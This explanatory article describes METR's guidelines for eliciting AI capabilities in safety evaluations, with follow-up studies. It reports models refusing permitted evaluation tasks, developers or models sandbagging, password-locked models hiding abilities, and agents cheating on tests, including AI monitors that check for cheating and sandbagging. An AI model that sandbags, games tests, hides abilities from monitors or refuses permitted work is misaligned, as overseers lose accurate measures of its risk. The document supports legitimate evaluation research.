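# METR's guidelines for capability elicitation in AI evaluations

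## Why a capability test can understate what a model can do

METR's guidelines for capability elicitation, published in March 2024, are recommendations for people who test what AI models can do. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Capability elicitation is what testers do after a model's initial training to bring out its full ability on a task, such as writing better prompts, adding tools, training the model a little further or letting it compute for longer. The guidelines cover how much elicitation an evaluator should do before reporting a score, and how to treat the failures that remain.

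METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests models it did not develop. It is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Much of its work has consisted of dangerous-capability evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines these as tests of whether an AI system is approaching, or has already passed, a level of ability that would enable severe harm. Testing the harmful act itself from start to finish is often unethical or too expensive, so evaluators set proxy tasks and reason from the results.

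### A model and the program around it

A model is a program, usually one that has learned from data, that takes inputs and generates outputs. An agent can plan, carry out a task over many steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Both definitions come from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than 100 scientists and officials contributed. A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, also called a harness. The scaffold is a program that gives the model its task, reads the reply, runs any command the reply contains, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step.

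Any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, so a weakness in either can lower the score. METR gives the example of a bug in the agent's code that cuts off the task instructions before they reach the model. If the task was to repair a web server and the lost lines named the fault, the agent could score zero because of a formatting mistake. In less obvious cases, a model may refuse to do research because it wrongly believes that it has no internet access, or submit its answer unchecked with most of its token budget (the amount of text it may process and produce in one attempt) unused. A little extra training or a line in the prompt would probably fix either problem.

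Such repairs are examples of post-training enhancements, which are any improvements to a model or its scaffold after pretraining, the long and expensive first phase of training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, sorts these enhancements into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It also estimates how much more pretraining computation would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount as each technique. For most of the techniques surveyed, the estimate was 5 to 30 times as much. The one-time cost was below 10% of the cost of pretraining in every case and often below 0.1%, although some techniques made each later use of the model up to about 100 times as expensive.

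The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with further elicitation. An evaluator who under-elicits a model reports a score that is too low, and readers often cannot tell. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the tester had turned reasoning on. They argue that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it applies only to the configuration tested.

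### Why the error matters most below a threshold

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not bring it out. One clean success is enough to show that a model can do something, but evidence that it falls short of a danger threshold consists of failures, so weak elicitation does more harm there. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Its main example is a benchmark of software flaws called buffer overflows, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5%. With a new scaffold built by a later team, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

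Anyone who had judged GPT-4 Turbo safe because of its 5% score would have been badly wrong. The case may not generalise, since it concerns one narrow skill and a scaffold that specialists built for that skill, but it shows that the error can be large enough to reverse a safety judgement.

Repeating the tasks with the same setup does not remove the problem. The example protocol that METR released alongside the guidelines has a sensible rule for random error: an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a model lies below a threshold should repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above it. Repetition narrows the interval around the score that the setup produces, but if the setup is poor, that score still understates what the model can do.

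A test can also fail to establish an upper bound on a model's abilities because its tasks are too easy. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get an upper bound quickly, but the results alone weren't enough to set one. It judged the model roughly in line with earlier trends partly on the basis of other evidence, including a little that Anthropic supplied. Better elicitation doesn't solve this problem, because it addresses misleading failures, whereas an upper bound requires failures that reflect the model's real limits.

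### Three reasons to measure what is reachable

METR wants a model's test score to represent what the model could do with a plausible amount of enhancement, rather than what it does as it stands, and gives three reasons.

Someone may modify a model after it is tested. A developer may release its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, a thief may copy them, or an employee may alter the model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and an evaluation of the original is weak evidence of what the fine-tuned version can do.

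Even if the weights are secure, the many users of a widely deployed model will together try a wider range of prompts and tools than any test team, and it is hard to put a limit on what clever prompting might achieve. What users could get the model to do depends on who they are. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, notes that malicious actors vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

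Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, whether a developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. METR reasons that such gaming is harder if the evaluation includes an active effort to raise the model's performance.

According to the FAQ to METR's protocol, a developer that wants a low score rarely has to do anything dishonest, because a model fine-tuned as a helpful assistant tends to do badly on long autonomous tasks until someone adapts it to them. Elicitation corrects this. It would not correct a model trained to fail the specific test tasks, since elicitation is supposed to improve performance across a general range of tasks without targeting the test items. The guidelines therefore protect best against developers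 who simply leave a model unadapted, which METR thought was more likely than training it to fail.

### What METR released in March 2024

The guidelines were part of a package that METR numbered version 0.1 and described as a "beta" and an early working draft. METR expected the package to contain many bugs and mistakes, but published it anyway because there were few concrete, runnable proposals for testing autonomous capabilities and models might improve substantially in the near future.

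The package contained a suite of tasks, from jobs of a few minutes to projects that take an experienced person a week or more. Few tasks were at the hard end. METR wrote most of them from scratch so that models would not have memorised the answers, and estimated their difficulty by how long a qualified person needs. It made some tasks public as a starting point for a dev set, which evaluators may use to improve their agent, and kept others private for the test set, which produces the reported score. The software included a standard format for writing tasks and a limited "workbench" for running them. The elicitation guidelines described a level of effort that METR hoped a small, experienced team could manage within a month. The team does basic elicitation first, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

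The example protocol tied these parts together. It covered only the risks from systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without humans as the bottleneck, and it left aside, for instance, a chatbot that gives dangerous scientific advice. Its scoring method shows how much can hang on elicitation. METR divided the tasks into seven levels by human working time, each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total, L. The agent's "horizon" in hours is then

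H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's illustrations, an agent succeeds on all of the shortest tasks, on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the next four levels, and on none above. The sum of these rates, L, is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. METR thought that a horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%) unlikely. If poor tools halved this agent's success on everything but the shortest tasks, L would fall to 2.17 and the horizon to about 20 minutes, well under one hour, even though the model itself had not changed. Because L is an exponent in the horizon formula, each point lost to poor tools divides the horizon by four. METR's protocol therefore calls for adding a safety margin to the measured score to allow for later improvements.

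When METR released the guidelines, it had not yet used the method in a full evaluation or tested whether failures fall into the groups it proposed. It asked readers to treat its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiment

METR published the guidelines with one measurement study, which tried to estimate how much elicitation adds to a model's performance, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

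METR ran the GPT-4 base model, the first public release and the June 2023 update in the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. All three share the same pretraining, so differences between them come from OpenAI's post-training, the later work that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. METR then kept the June 2023 model fixed and improved the scaffold in stages. It first switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. METR also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same scaffolds.

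The agents faced 195 tasks in 12 families, some of METR's own making and some from public benchmarks.

| Category | Families | Tasks | Share of the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | 4 | 151 | 61% | Research questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants |
| Coding and computer systems | 6 | 41 | 36% | Repairing a faulty server |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | 2% | A beginner's hacking puzzle |
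| AI research and development | 1 | 1 | 1% | Fine-tuning an image classifier |

Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point.

The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points (the rounded figures give 25), about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's improvements to the scaffold then raised the rate from 30±6% to 38±6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold using the same model. METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can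 easily lower performance by accident.

METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agency before testing it, because skipping that step lowers scores so much. This is well supported, at least for these models. METR also concluded, tentatively, that further dramatic gains appear hard to achieve once a developer has done this fine-tuning competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The caution is justified because the intervals are so wide that the data are consistent with no gain and with a gain well above eight points.

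The measured gains may be too high. METR chose tasks in a range of difficulty that suited its current agents, and for some task families it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent had some success. This selection exaggerates the differences between agents of about that strength. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% score may itself understate what that model can do, and a higher starting score would shrink the 26-point gain.

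Other features of the study may have led it to underestimate how much elicitation can add. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed one kind of training and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. It did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It developed its improvements mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the gap between the two models and made the gain from elicitation look small by comparison. Most important for safety, only three of the 195 tasks concerned cybersecurity or AI research. OpenAI had presumably done less to tune its models for dangerous skills than for everyday ones, so easy gains in dangerous skills may remain. The buffer-overflow result, with a model of the same era, is consistent with this.

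Later experiments also give reason to doubt that the eight points are typical. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, the source of a fifth of METR's score. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points excluding runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points counting those runs as failures. One scaffold had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not support this.

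METR's token budget is also dated. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 200 times METR's allowance. On several benchmarks, including difficult mathematics and cybersecurity, scores kept rising well past the budgets that published evaluations usually set. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a limit that was generous for GPT-4 can hide more of what a current model can do.

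## How the procedure works, from first tools to final report

The final score in METR's procedure is an estimate that includes credit for tasks where a little more elicitation would probably have removed the failure, even if nobody has done all of that work.

### Basic elicitation

The evaluator first turns the model into a competent agent by fine-tuning it and giving it the best scaffold available. The fine-tuning must at least get the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands on a computer and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its context (the text it can take in at one time). METR supplied some baseline agents but expected AI developers to have much better ones, with stronger browsing tools, better use of images and more computation per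 action.

To check this work, the evaluator compares the model with older ones. It should not be noticeably worse than the previous generation at basics such as following instructions, keeping to the format its tools expect and making a reasonable attempt at the goal. If it is, the setup may be the cause. For example, METR's founder says in the interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that a model can look much less intelligent than it is if the tester uses a different message format from the one in its training.

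Developers often have several fine-tuned versions of a model and several scaffolds. The reported score must come from the best of them. The evaluator can run many versions and take the highest score, or run a few and explain why those should do best, for example because they led on a relevant benchmark. Each attempt also needs enough computation. METR's example protocol sets the minimum computing budget at twice the cost of human labour for the task, so a task that would take $200 of an engineer's time would get at least $400 of computing.

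### Sorting the failures

Even a well-prepared agent will fail some tasks. METR sorts these failures into three types: spurious, real and trade-off.

A spurious failure is easy to fix and does not reflect a limit of the model's ability. For example, a model may refuse a task on ethical grounds, which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably change, or it may do half the job and suggest that somebody else finish it. The main test is whether a small fix, such as a little training data or a change to the scaffold, would work on almost every kind of task. For failures that come from a model's habits, METR adds three tests: whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake, whether GPT-4 could learn to recognise it with high accuracy, and whether it recurs, mostly in the same direction. Failures caused by bugs in the agent, the task or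 the computers that run the test always count as spurious.

A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn what it lacks. For example, a model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task. A real failure does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because METR accepts that the cause may be a scaffold that isn't sophisticated enough, and that a better one would take a lot of labour to build.

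A trade-off failure is easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. An agent may also abandon an approach too soon, but after the evaluator teaches it to persist, it may waste time on hopeless approaches.

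Similar mistakes can count as spurious in one case and real in another. If a model always underestimates how many tokens an approach will use, one sentence in the prompt might correct it, so the failure is spurious. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, no such sentence exists, and METR calls the failure real. Not knowing today's date is a spurious failure because the evaluator can put the date in every prompt, but not knowing a fact that matters to only one task is a real failure.

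The failures that are hardest to classify look like bugs. For example, an agent's browsing tool might leave out a table containing a figure the agent needs. Broken tools normally count as bugs, but the fix here may be a few lines of code for that one site. An evaluator who adds such code for every site in the tests ends up with an agent tailored to the tests, so METR treats the failure as a trade-off to the extent that the fix is specific to one site. A fault that garbled every page would be spurious, since one fix would help everywhere.

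METR was already making such judgements when it tested GPT-4 before its release. Barnes told Filan that an early version often wrote as if its context contained text that wasn't there, presumably because web pages in its training data referred to missing images or passages. The team expected fine-tuning to fix this, so they corrected the mistake whenever they saw it, and Barnes says later models have largely stopped making it. This is a single successful prediction, reported by one of the people who made it. The team was less sure that fine-tuning would fix false statements that arise because a model misjudges how much it knows.

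### Work on the dev set

Barnes told Filan that evaluators should keep the dev set and the test set separate. A prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks is a fair part of the agent, because anyone could leave it in place all the time, but a hint for one particular task makes the score partly reflect the evaluator's knowledge. In Filan's example, a tester with 50 worrying tasks would tune the agent on 10 and score it on the other 40. Barnes added that the test tasks should ideally differ from the dev tasks about as much as real-world work differs from the test tasks. The drop in performance from the dev set to the test set then gives some idea of the drop to expect in real-world work.

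The evaluator runs the agent on the dev set, finds the most important causes of failure, deals with each according to its type, and then repeats the process.

- **Spurious failures:** fix the cause or patch over the failure, which means correcting the mistake by hand in that run.
- **Trade-off failures:** train the model or improve the scaffold, while trying not to overfit, that is, to tailor the agent so closely to the dev tasks that the gains do not carry over. METR suggests a further set of training tasks for this purpose.
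- **Real failures:** make a good-faith attempt to remove them by the same means.

The evaluator may also patch over a particular trade-off or real failure instead of fixing it, but must then do the same on the test set.

The cycle ends when the evaluator has fixed or patched every spurious failure and has either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types then emerge. The second option keeps the work finite when each repair exposes another problem. METR gives no reason for choosing five. "Addressed" leaves room for judgement, because trying to remove a real failure counts as addressing it even if the attempt doesn't succeed.

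### Correcting the test score

The evaluator next runs the agent on the test set and identifies the cause of every failure. For a spurious failure, METR allows any of three corrections:

1. Fix the cause and run the task again.
2. Patch over the mistake and let the agent continue from that point.
3. Count the run as a success.

Trade-off failures are treated the same way if the evaluator decided during the dev-set work to patch them. Otherwise, the evaluator must have made a reasonable attempt to fix at least the five most important types on the dev set, and any that remain on the test set count as failures. Real failures also count, except any type the evaluator had already decided to patch.

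To illustrate how these choices affect a score, suppose an agent attempts 20 test tasks and succeeds on 8. Of its 12 failures, 5 are spurious, 3 are due to trade-offs and 4 are real.

| Treatment of the failures | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 8 | 40% |
| Rerun the 5 spurious failures, of which 3 now succeed | 11 | 55% |
| Count all 5 spurious failures as successes | 13 | 65% |
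| Count the 3 trade-off failures as successes too | 16 | 80% |

The rules permit all three corrected scores, though the last is allowed only if the evaluator had chosen to patch those trade-offs. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 60%, the promise would apply or not depending on whether the evaluator reran the spurious failures or counted them as successes. The two methods differ by ten points because the agent still fails two of the tasks after the repair. Counting those tasks as successes assumes that the spurious problem was the only obstacle, and METR's experience with GPT-4 suggests that this is often wrong. Barnes told Filan that when the team patched one problem, the model tended to fail at another. Rerunning gives a more accurate score, but counting is quicker and errs on the side of caution if the main worry is missing a dangerous ability.

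The labels matter as much as the choice of correction, since each one changes the score here by five percentage points. If the evaluator mistook two of the real failures for spurious ones and counted them as successes, the score would rise from 65% to 75%, and if they labelled two spurious failures as real, it would fall to 55%. METR's *Resources*, the overview page for the 2024 package, lists errors in both directions among the method's weaknesses. It also says that some easily fixed limitations may never appear as a specific failure to label, and that finding and correcting failures at test time may take a lot of labour.

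In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a shift of similar size in a real benchmark. τ-Bench Airline tests whether an agent can serve an airline's customers while following a policy document. The researchers used AI judges to look for results that the benchmark had marked wrongly, then checked each question by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. METR would class most of these as task bugs. The share of tasks that an agent solved on all five of its attempts, averaged over 13 agents, was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% without the flawed tasks.

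Those two averages imply that the agents solved fewer than 2% of the flawed tasks this reliably, so removing that half of the benchmark was bound to roughly double the score. If the researchers had counted every flawed task as a success, the average would have been 70%. By removing the flawed tasks, they in effect assumed that the agents would do as well on repaired versions as on the sound tasks. Only a rerun could test that assumption.

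METR found flawed tasks in its own suite too. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in which METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks then in the suite and updated 53, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat.

### Auditing the sorting

Because so much depends on the labels, METR wants outsiders to be able to check them. A reviewer reads the transcripts of the test runs, which record what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the output it received. Every run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer confirms that the failure was real or a trade-off, and that at least one of the following holds:

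- It did not appear on the dev set.
- It is a real failure that the evaluator tried and failed to fix on the dev set.
- It is a trade-off that the evaluator fixed on the dev set, but the fix did not carry over.
- It remained after the evaluator had addressed the five biggest sources of failure.

Taken literally, METR's wording requires either the right label or one of these four conditions. METR presumably meant to require both, because the literal reading would excuse a spurious failure merely for being new on the test set, and evaluators are supposed to correct all spurious failures. Under either reading, the first condition has a weakness, because an evaluator with a small or narrow dev set will see few types of failure there, and can then leave more trade-offs uncorrected on the test set and still pass the audit.

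Reading transcripts can expose serious problems that a score hides. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking puzzles. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically sent through the tool for submitting answers. The scoring had recorded these refusals as failures to solve the puzzle. They count as spurious failures under METR's rules, but it was impossible to tell from the transcripts how many puzzles the model would have solved if it had tried. The institute also acknowledged that it could not tell from its data which problems would be solved by different prompting or a different scaffold, which an auditor needs to know to check METR's labels.

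An auditor with thousands of transcripts has to choose which to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks with very different results on repeated attempts, and cases where a model solved harder tasks but failed easier ones. In the paper's example, searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. When a label requires judgement, the paper recommends using several human raters, who ideally don't know what result the researcher expects.

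Software can do part of the transcript reading, though not yet reliably. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four kinds of flaw and compared the results with human judgements. Both models did worst on tool failures, which are close to what METR calls bugs. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the cases people had confirmed, but judging by its reported scores, about five in six of its warnings were false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. There were few confirmed cases, so these figures are very uncertain.

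The AI reviewers may have struggled in large part because they lacked context. Failed commands are common in agent transcripts, and a reader has to know what the benchmark's designers intended to tell whether a failure reveals a flaw. The designers of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, left out software packages on purpose, but the AI reviewers sometimes reported this as a fault. Some flaws were obvious once someone looked, such as a CORE-Bench task that rejected "light blue" because the expected answer was "blue". Many cases remained ambiguous even to the human graders, who had to settle them by discussion.

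### Red flags

Scores alone can reveal some problems, before anyone reads a transcript. METR expects an agent to succeed on nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, with a smooth decline in between. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass. Widely varying scores on a single task are also suspicious. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts, the instructions may have two plausible readings, or the agent may sometimes crash.

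If the total falls significantly after the evaluator removes or repeats runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Correcting spurious failures normally means repeating failed runs, which can only raise the total or leave it unchanged, so a fall suggests that someone has discarded successes. METR also worries that evaluators will dismiss successes as false, and it limits the grounds for doing so.

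If the agent does much better on the dev set than on the test set, the evaluator may have overfitted the agent to the dev tasks, especially if it also fails in different ways on the two sets. METR suggests testing a version less closely tuned to them. If that version does better on the test set, the extra tuning was lowering the agent's test score.

### The trial run, the report and the declarations

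METR also wants evaluators to try the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, whose abilities they already know well. An unexpectedly low score would suggest a fault in the procedure. In a footnote, METR promised to provide a specific expected score once it had run such a trial itself. Until then, evaluators could compare their results only with "reasonable expectations". METR also mentioned an optional, stricter check that uses a model trained to hide its ability unless it is given a password.

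The evaluators then write a report. They read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and describe in words why the agent failed. They also list each red flag and explain either how they dealt with it or why it is no cause for concern. Finally, they make two declarations:

1. They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and do not think another team could significantly beat their test score.
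2. They believe that any safety margin is large enough, so that the projected score will not significantly understate what the model can do after more elicitation, scaling or time.

In the first declaration, the evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably bring large improvements. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week, and the evaluators don't have to rule that out. METR's protocol frames the same standard as whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the score.

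METR wanted both declarations tested against later evidence. To test the first, another team would try to improve the model's performance significantly. To test the second, someone would later measure what agents built on the model could do and compare this with the projection. METR did not specify who should run these checks, how long they should wait, or how large an improvement would show that a declaration had been wrong.

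## How much effort is enough, and how the assumptions held up in use

An evaluator can always try one more prompt or tool, so METR's procedure needs a stopping point. In 2024, METR put it at about a month of work. In the FAQ to its protocol, METR argues that if a developer's own team cannot bring out much greater capabilities in a month, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort.

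METR concedes that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick. If the trick improved the model's reasoning on every task, it would be hard to spot from the failures alone. METR also concedes that later progress in building agents may make it easy to do what now takes a large effort. That possibility matters most for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot withdraw it when techniques improve.

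METR chose a month because it seemed a reasonable time for a developer to pause a release or a larger training run. It had no measurements of how soon the gains from elicitation run out. The target cost was under $2 million per evaluation. Ten evaluations a year would cost up to $20 million, and METR thought spending much more might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers.

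### The safety margin

The safety margin is meant to cover improvements made after the month ends. Under METR's protocol, a developer measures a model's score, adjusts it for further scaling or elicitation, and compares the result with the threshold for what it plans to do next. The adjustment has to allow for what a larger model could do if the developer plans to train one, and for other people's fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights.

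The protocol's score, H = 4^L / 60 hours, shows how much a later improvement can matter. METR's first illustrative agent, with an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours, succeeds on half the tasks at level 3, which take a person one to four hours. If further elicitation raised that rate from 0.5 to 0.7, L would be 3.54 and the horizon would be

H = 4^3.54 / 60 ≈ 2.3 hours.

A gain of 20 percentage points at one level lengthens the horizon by about a third. The same gain at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 would lengthen it to 3.9 hours. Adding a margin m to L multiplies the horizon by 4^m, so an agent stays below a threshold of T hours only if its measured horizon is below T / 4^m. With a four-hour threshold and a margin of 0.6, the limit is 1.74 hours, and METR's first agent would only just pass.

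METR did not say how large the margin should be. It offered its GPT-4 experiment as a rough guide and hoped that later experiments would show how the horizon grows with elicitation effort.

A theoretical model helps to show what the margin has to cover. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat an evaluation as a series of tests for increasing levels of danger, in which the evaluator reports the highest level that the AI system demonstrates. Suppose the tests are equally sensitive at every level. If the system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the evaluator detects the crossing is

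P = 1 − e^(−k(y − y*)),

where k is the sensitivity of the tests. Halving k doubles the distance that the system must go past the threshold before the evaluator has a given chance of noticing. Poor elicitation plausibly lowers k, so a team that elicits less needs a larger margin. Bova and colleagues expect it to be hard to put accurate numbers on a real evaluation, so the formula cannot yet supply the figure that METR left open.

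The protocol's score is different from the 50% time horizon in METR's later reports. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a person needs. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. At t = H₅₀ the predicted success rate is one half. This method uses a time for each task instead of seven broad levels, so thresholds set for one score do not carry over to the other.

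### Whether spurious failures are easy to fix

METR got an early test of its ideas in 2024, when it evaluated o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It had about ten days with the models, a third of the month that its own standard assumed. Neither did better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on what they could do. A few days' work on the scaffold had already raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The evaluators could hardly have declared, as METR's guidelines require, that they knew of no easy way to improve the result.

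METR later tested an early version of the full o1 model. One commentator took about 70% of the failures to be spurious and expected large gains from fixing them. A METR staff member replied that METR's criteria for "spurious" were rather broad and covered many problems that small changes to the scaffold would probably not fix. The staff member estimated that in experiments with earlier models, about half of the issues METR classed as spurious were fixable with little effort.

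That estimate is informal, but it undermines the 2024 definition, under which every spurious failure is easy to fix. It also means that counting spurious failures as successes without rerunning them, as METR's rules allow, can badly overstate what a little more work would achieve. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and 42 of those failures (70%) are spurious. Counting all 42 as successes would raise the score from 40% to 82%, but if only half of them would succeed after a small fix, the score should be 61%.

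The same staff member reported that after o1-preview's release, other developers' scaffolds, such as AIDE, substantially improved its coding. METR had warned that outsiders might find such gains after an evaluation ended.

### Recovering abilities that someone has hidden

When a model fails a task, an evaluator rarely knows whether more elicitation would have let it succeed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it. A password-locked model does well on a task only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model. METR proposed an optional check in which evaluators would run the whole elicitation procedure on such a model, without the password, and confirm that the lock did not affect the final score.

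Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested the fine-tuning part of this idea in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when a password was present and to copy a weaker model's poor answers otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password in coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code.

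For tasks that needed a long written answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example carries less information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, and sometimes unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password. When the researchers had only weak demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) still recovered most of the performance if the demonstrations were not too poor.

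These results support METR's view that a small amount of training can remove a refusal or a bad habit when the model already has the ability. But when the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, fine-tuning did not restore its full hidden performance, however many examples the researchers used. Evaluators may face this problem with a model whose abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. The experiment tested only fine-tuning, on small models with an artificial lock, so it provides little evidence about gains from tools and scaffolds.

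### The checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's practice had changed by the time it reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then checked how much its treatment of doubtful runs affected the estimate.

Reviewers read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools the agent lacked. METR also searched 385 runs for cheating, in which a model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. An AI monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14. METR's standard method marks these as failures.

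| Treatment of the runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven flawed tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | about 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven flawed tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |

All four estimates lie within the original confidence interval, and METR judged that none would change its conclusion that the risk was low. In its 2024 guidelines, METR told evaluators to correct spurious failures in the final score. Here it left them in the main estimate and reported the correction as a separate check. One reason for caution was that METR had looked for flaws only in failed runs, so removing the flawed tasks could hardly lower the score. Removing them raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28% too, which suggests the flaws did not distort the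 comparison between the two models.

METR also checked whether a larger token budget would help. METR intended its earlier limit of 2 million tokens per attempt to be high enough not to restrict models' performance, but in the online discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter who appears to work at METR conceded that the limit was possibly outdated. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens, its highest budget up to that point, partly because the model's scaffold used more tokens per action. The model used them productively, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest.

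METR again had little time. It received a first version of the model on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and had to rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR relied in part on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any elicitation method known to improve performance drastically.

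METR also checked whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It found no sign of this in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. An AI monitor scanned some of them and raised seven warnings, all false. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR called its evidence weak because a model might sandbag without showing it in its reasoning.

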